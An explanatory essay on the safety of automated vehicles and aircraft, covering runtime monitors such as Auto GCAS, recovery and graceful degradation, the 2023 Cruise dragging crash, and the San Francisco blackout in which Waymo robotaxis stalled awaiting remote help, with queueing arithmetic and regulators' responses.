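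The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the manoeuvre's failure rate in the conditions tested is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, which is better than the 1% assumed for the braking car's backup. This rate doesn't measure how often the system would miss a real danger.

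The developers worked hard to avoid false alarms. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a pull-up in time. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

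I am cautious about expecting similar results for learned controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It also supervises a human, and when a pilot passes out, the terrain map and navigation system are unaffected. The pilot and the monitor therefore fail for different reasons, whereas a monitor that shares a camera with a neural network can fail for the same reason as the network. Even so, the paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced flight controllers in the near term, and the standards body ASTM has published recommendations for it.

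Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. A US defence research programme on air combat put a learned agent in control for several flights against simulated opponents, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). A team from the Air Force and MIT took another kind of neural network from training to live flight within six months (*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the layers of protection for such a flight test. A runtime monitor prevents collisions, the aircraft's built-in safety limits act as a second switch, and a human safety pilot is ready to take over. A few flights with a safety pilot on board show that this arrangement is workable, but not how often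 the neural network would fail without these protections.

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending filter on the same aircraft in September 2024, but with a human pilot in place of a learned controller. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter kept the aircraft inside the altitude and position limits in every test. The g-force slightly exceeded its limits in some tests, because the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. The model also left out wind. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth.

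Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, counting small g-force violations as acceptable. Singletary also runs a company that sells such safety software. Even if the 14 tests had been a random sample of real use, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did use a barrier filter to override a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but in a simulation of the X-62A, where the simulator gave the filter the aircraft's state and the filter did not have to estimate it from camera images.

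## Recovering from failure, and failures across a whole fleet

Even with a good monitor and backup controller, a car will sometimes end up damaged or stuck in the road. The harm then depends on how well it recovers and how many other cars fail at the same time.

### Measuring recovery

Engineers often measure resilience by plotting a machine's performance Q over time, with 1 for full function and 0 for none. After a failure, the curve drops, stays low for a while and then rises, though not always back to 1. An engineer can set separate limits for the depth of the drop, the time until recovery and the final level, or combine depth and time into the total performance lost:

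loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

By this measure, a robotaxi that drives at half speed for 20 minutes and one that stops completely for 10 minutes both lose 10 minutes of service. The stopped taxi might also block an ambulance leaving a fire station, but Q covers only the taxi's own service, so the ambulance's delay needs a separate measure.

### Carrying on with damage

The half-speed taxi is an example of graceful degradation, in which a machine that loses a part keeps some of its function. In 2014, Mueller and D'Andrea showed that a quadcopter that loses a propeller can still hold its position and land if it gives up control of its heading and spins continuously. They designed their controller by hand. A learned controller, described by O'Connell and colleagues in 2024, detects a failed motor from the aircraft's motion, without a speed sensor on each motor, and shifts the work to the others.

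Walking robots can adapt to damage by trial and error. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a simulator to find about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, and recorded how fast each one was. After damage, the robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed and updated its predictions for similar gaits. In under two minutes, it found a gait that worked, even with a leg missing.

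Trial and error works when a failed attempt does little harm. A walking robot can stumble several times, but a car with faulty brakes can't experiment in traffic, so it usually has to stop.

### The safe stop

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the end of a safe stop a "minimal risk condition". At level 4, the car must reach this condition without human help, whereas at level 3 it may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, may be closer to level 3.

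Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but a vehicle needs working steering and a clear view to the side to get there. The best available stop therefore depends on what has failed, and a recovery based on a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than doing nothing.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at about 7 miles per hour.

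Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact. But in the Cruise crash the car should not have moved at all, so a proof that it always reaches the kerb would not have prevented the injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash. Developers can't solve the problem just by making cars stop and wait after every possible contact, because the cars would block the road more often.

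### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies also use remote staff. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to a person, who advises it but does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such help, and lists what has to go right. The car must recognise that it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. The assistant must then have enough time and control to solve the problem, and must avoid mistakes that the car cannot detect, such as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. If each of these four conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only 81% of the time.

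Remote help adds a further weakness, because every car in the fleet depends on the same staff and often on the same phone networks.

### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 vehicles, and each vehicle fails once in 10,000 days on average. In the first fleet the vehicles fail independently, and in the second they all fail on the same day.

| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
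|---|---|---|
| Average vehicle failures per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days with at least one failure | about 35 a year | one in 27 years |
| Average failures on the worst 1 in 10,000 days | about 3 | 1,000 |

A company with the first fleet can handle its failures with one or two tow trucks. The second fleet can lose every vehicle in a day, but it has a 96% chance of having no failures in its first year. A company can't tell which kind of fleet it has from the average failure rate or a short record without failures.

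Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman's example of 1,000 robotaxis, 98% of which handle an emergency correctly. Because all the taxis run the same software, the other 20 may be in trouble at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

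Smart Cities Dive (2025) gives the utility's start time for the outage. Most of the other times come from Waymo's January filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
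| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car blocking firefighters, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
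| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of problems with driverless cars peak |
| Sunday afternoon | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the stops include some for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so not all were at dark signals. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, not cars.

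The 63 retrievals amount to less than one for every 100 dark signals crossed, which would be a fairly good record if they had been spread over a year. But they came in one evening, when the city's 911 operators were also handling about 40% more calls than usual.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city thinks these numbers are too low because its staff were too busy to record everything.

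### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo has not said how many remote assistants were on duty during the outage, but invented figures show how such a backlog develops. Suppose several thousand cars send λ = 100 requests a minute, and the staff can answer μ = 50. After t minutes,

cars waiting = (λ − μ) × t

wait for a new request = (λ − μ) × t / μ

After half an hour, 1,500 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait half an hour. The formula slightly overstates the growth, since a waiting car sends no new requests. If the company then suspends service and requests fall to 25 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour. A similar delay may explain why reports of problems in San Francisco peaked after the suspension.

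Adding 10% more staff would barely help, because 1,350 cars would still be waiting after half an hour. Halving the number of requests would prevent the queue altogether. Answering the most urgent requests first would also help. If 75 of the 1,500 waiting cars are blocking a junction or an ambulance, staff can deal with those in a minute and a half.

Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. In pictures of the outage, he also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Answering one car's request doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting, so someone has to manage the cars as a group.

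Lost phone connections may have contributed to the delay. LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson saying that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" delayed some confirmations. Waymo's later filing mentions only the number of requests, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the network.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

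Reducing the number of requests addresses the cause of the queue, but the confirmations were a precaution. If cars now cross dark junctions with fewer checks, a flaw in how they judge those junctions could affect many cars during the same blackout. Waymo would need to show that the checks it removed had rarely prevented a mistake.

Koopman called the outage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was not an edge case, because "California loses power all the time." Their criticism seems fair, since each car had a rule for dark signals and the company could have foreseen that a large blackout would cause many requests at once.

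Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. Its cars handled most dark signals correctly, but the ambulance delay is hard to reconcile with that position. At a conference on 9 January, the company had refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Three weeks later it disclosed the number of stops but not the number of stalled cars, and at the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

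### Later emergencies

Robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. This happened despite advance planning and a digital boundary (geofence) meant to keep the cars out of certain streets. Some reportedly ran out of battery. Some removals took three to four hours because tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the manual overrides meant to let emergency crews move the cars reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

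Waymo seems to have done better in a storm on 18 November 2026, when the city centre had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, and staff took half an hour to move one remotely to the right-hand lane (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026)). Five is far fewer than 63, but Waymo had a forecast to help it prepare, which it would not have for a substation fire. The main problem was crowds in July and water in November, so neither event shows whether the fix for dark signals works.

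### What regulators did

In February 2026, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked California to require emergency plans, joint exercises and data on stopped cars from autonomous vehicle companies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. In July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that they can clear stalled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data and cope with surges in traffic, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026).

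The same month, the federal regulator NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and asked for solutions. Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for such situations. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) also describes California's new notices of noncompliance, in force since 1 July. Companies must report these notices to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in some cases.

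California's November ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect immediately, while the bill and Lurie's demands were proposals. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action.

### Preparing for simultaneous failures

A fallback should not depend on a resource that the original failure can remove. In San Francisco, the power cut darkened the traffic signals and also hit the depots where the cars were supposed to return. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge in requests also delayed answers on the emergency hotline. Within a single car, a monitor that shares a camera with the controller has the same weakness. A fleet operator can provide backup power for its depots and separate staff for its hotline, and cars should be able to leave a junction and park without a network connection.

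Drills can reveal unnoticed dependencies. US airports must hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, and Koopman proposes something similar for robotaxis in San Francisco. A useful drill would have hundreds of cars send help requests at once while the city calls the hotline and tow trucks try to get through. A simulation could test the request queue more cheaply and more often, but it would not reveal a wrong phone number or an override that firefighters can't operate.

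The main protection against software faults is a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet gets each update first. Suppose an update to the braking controller causes a collision in 1 of every 100 encounters, and engineers need a day after the first collision to withdraw it. During that day, the fleet would have about six more collisions if every car had the update, or about 0.6 if a tenth of them did. With the smaller group, however, the first collision would take about two days to appear instead of four hours, so each stage has to last long enough for such a fault to show up.

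Staged release catches mostly common faults. A tenth of the fleet has only 400 encounters a week, so a week without a collision shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 130 encounters. The week is also unlikely to include a blackout, so the operator needs to simulate one before each release.

Someone must also have the authority to suspend service when it reaches a threshold set in advance. In the queue example, acting after 5 minutes leaves 250 cars waiting instead of 1,500. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and Lurie says he had to call Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The suspension plan should also cover how to clear cars already on the road, because stopping new rides does not remove the stalled ones.

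Suspending service too readily also disrupts riders' travel. ABC7 San Francisco quotes Smith's objection that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency-room technician still has to get to the hospital. As more people depend on robotaxis, a company could limit the disruption by closing only the affected area and finishing trips elsewhere.

Finally, reports of small failures need to reach the engineers who can fix them. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline during another emergency, without an effective response. The company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Engineers studying that evening's calls could have found the hotline's weakness before the blackout.

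Reports also have to be complete. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. SFMTA wants Waymo to report the location and duration of every long stop, because a total such as 1,593 doesn't show which ones block fire stations or bus routes.
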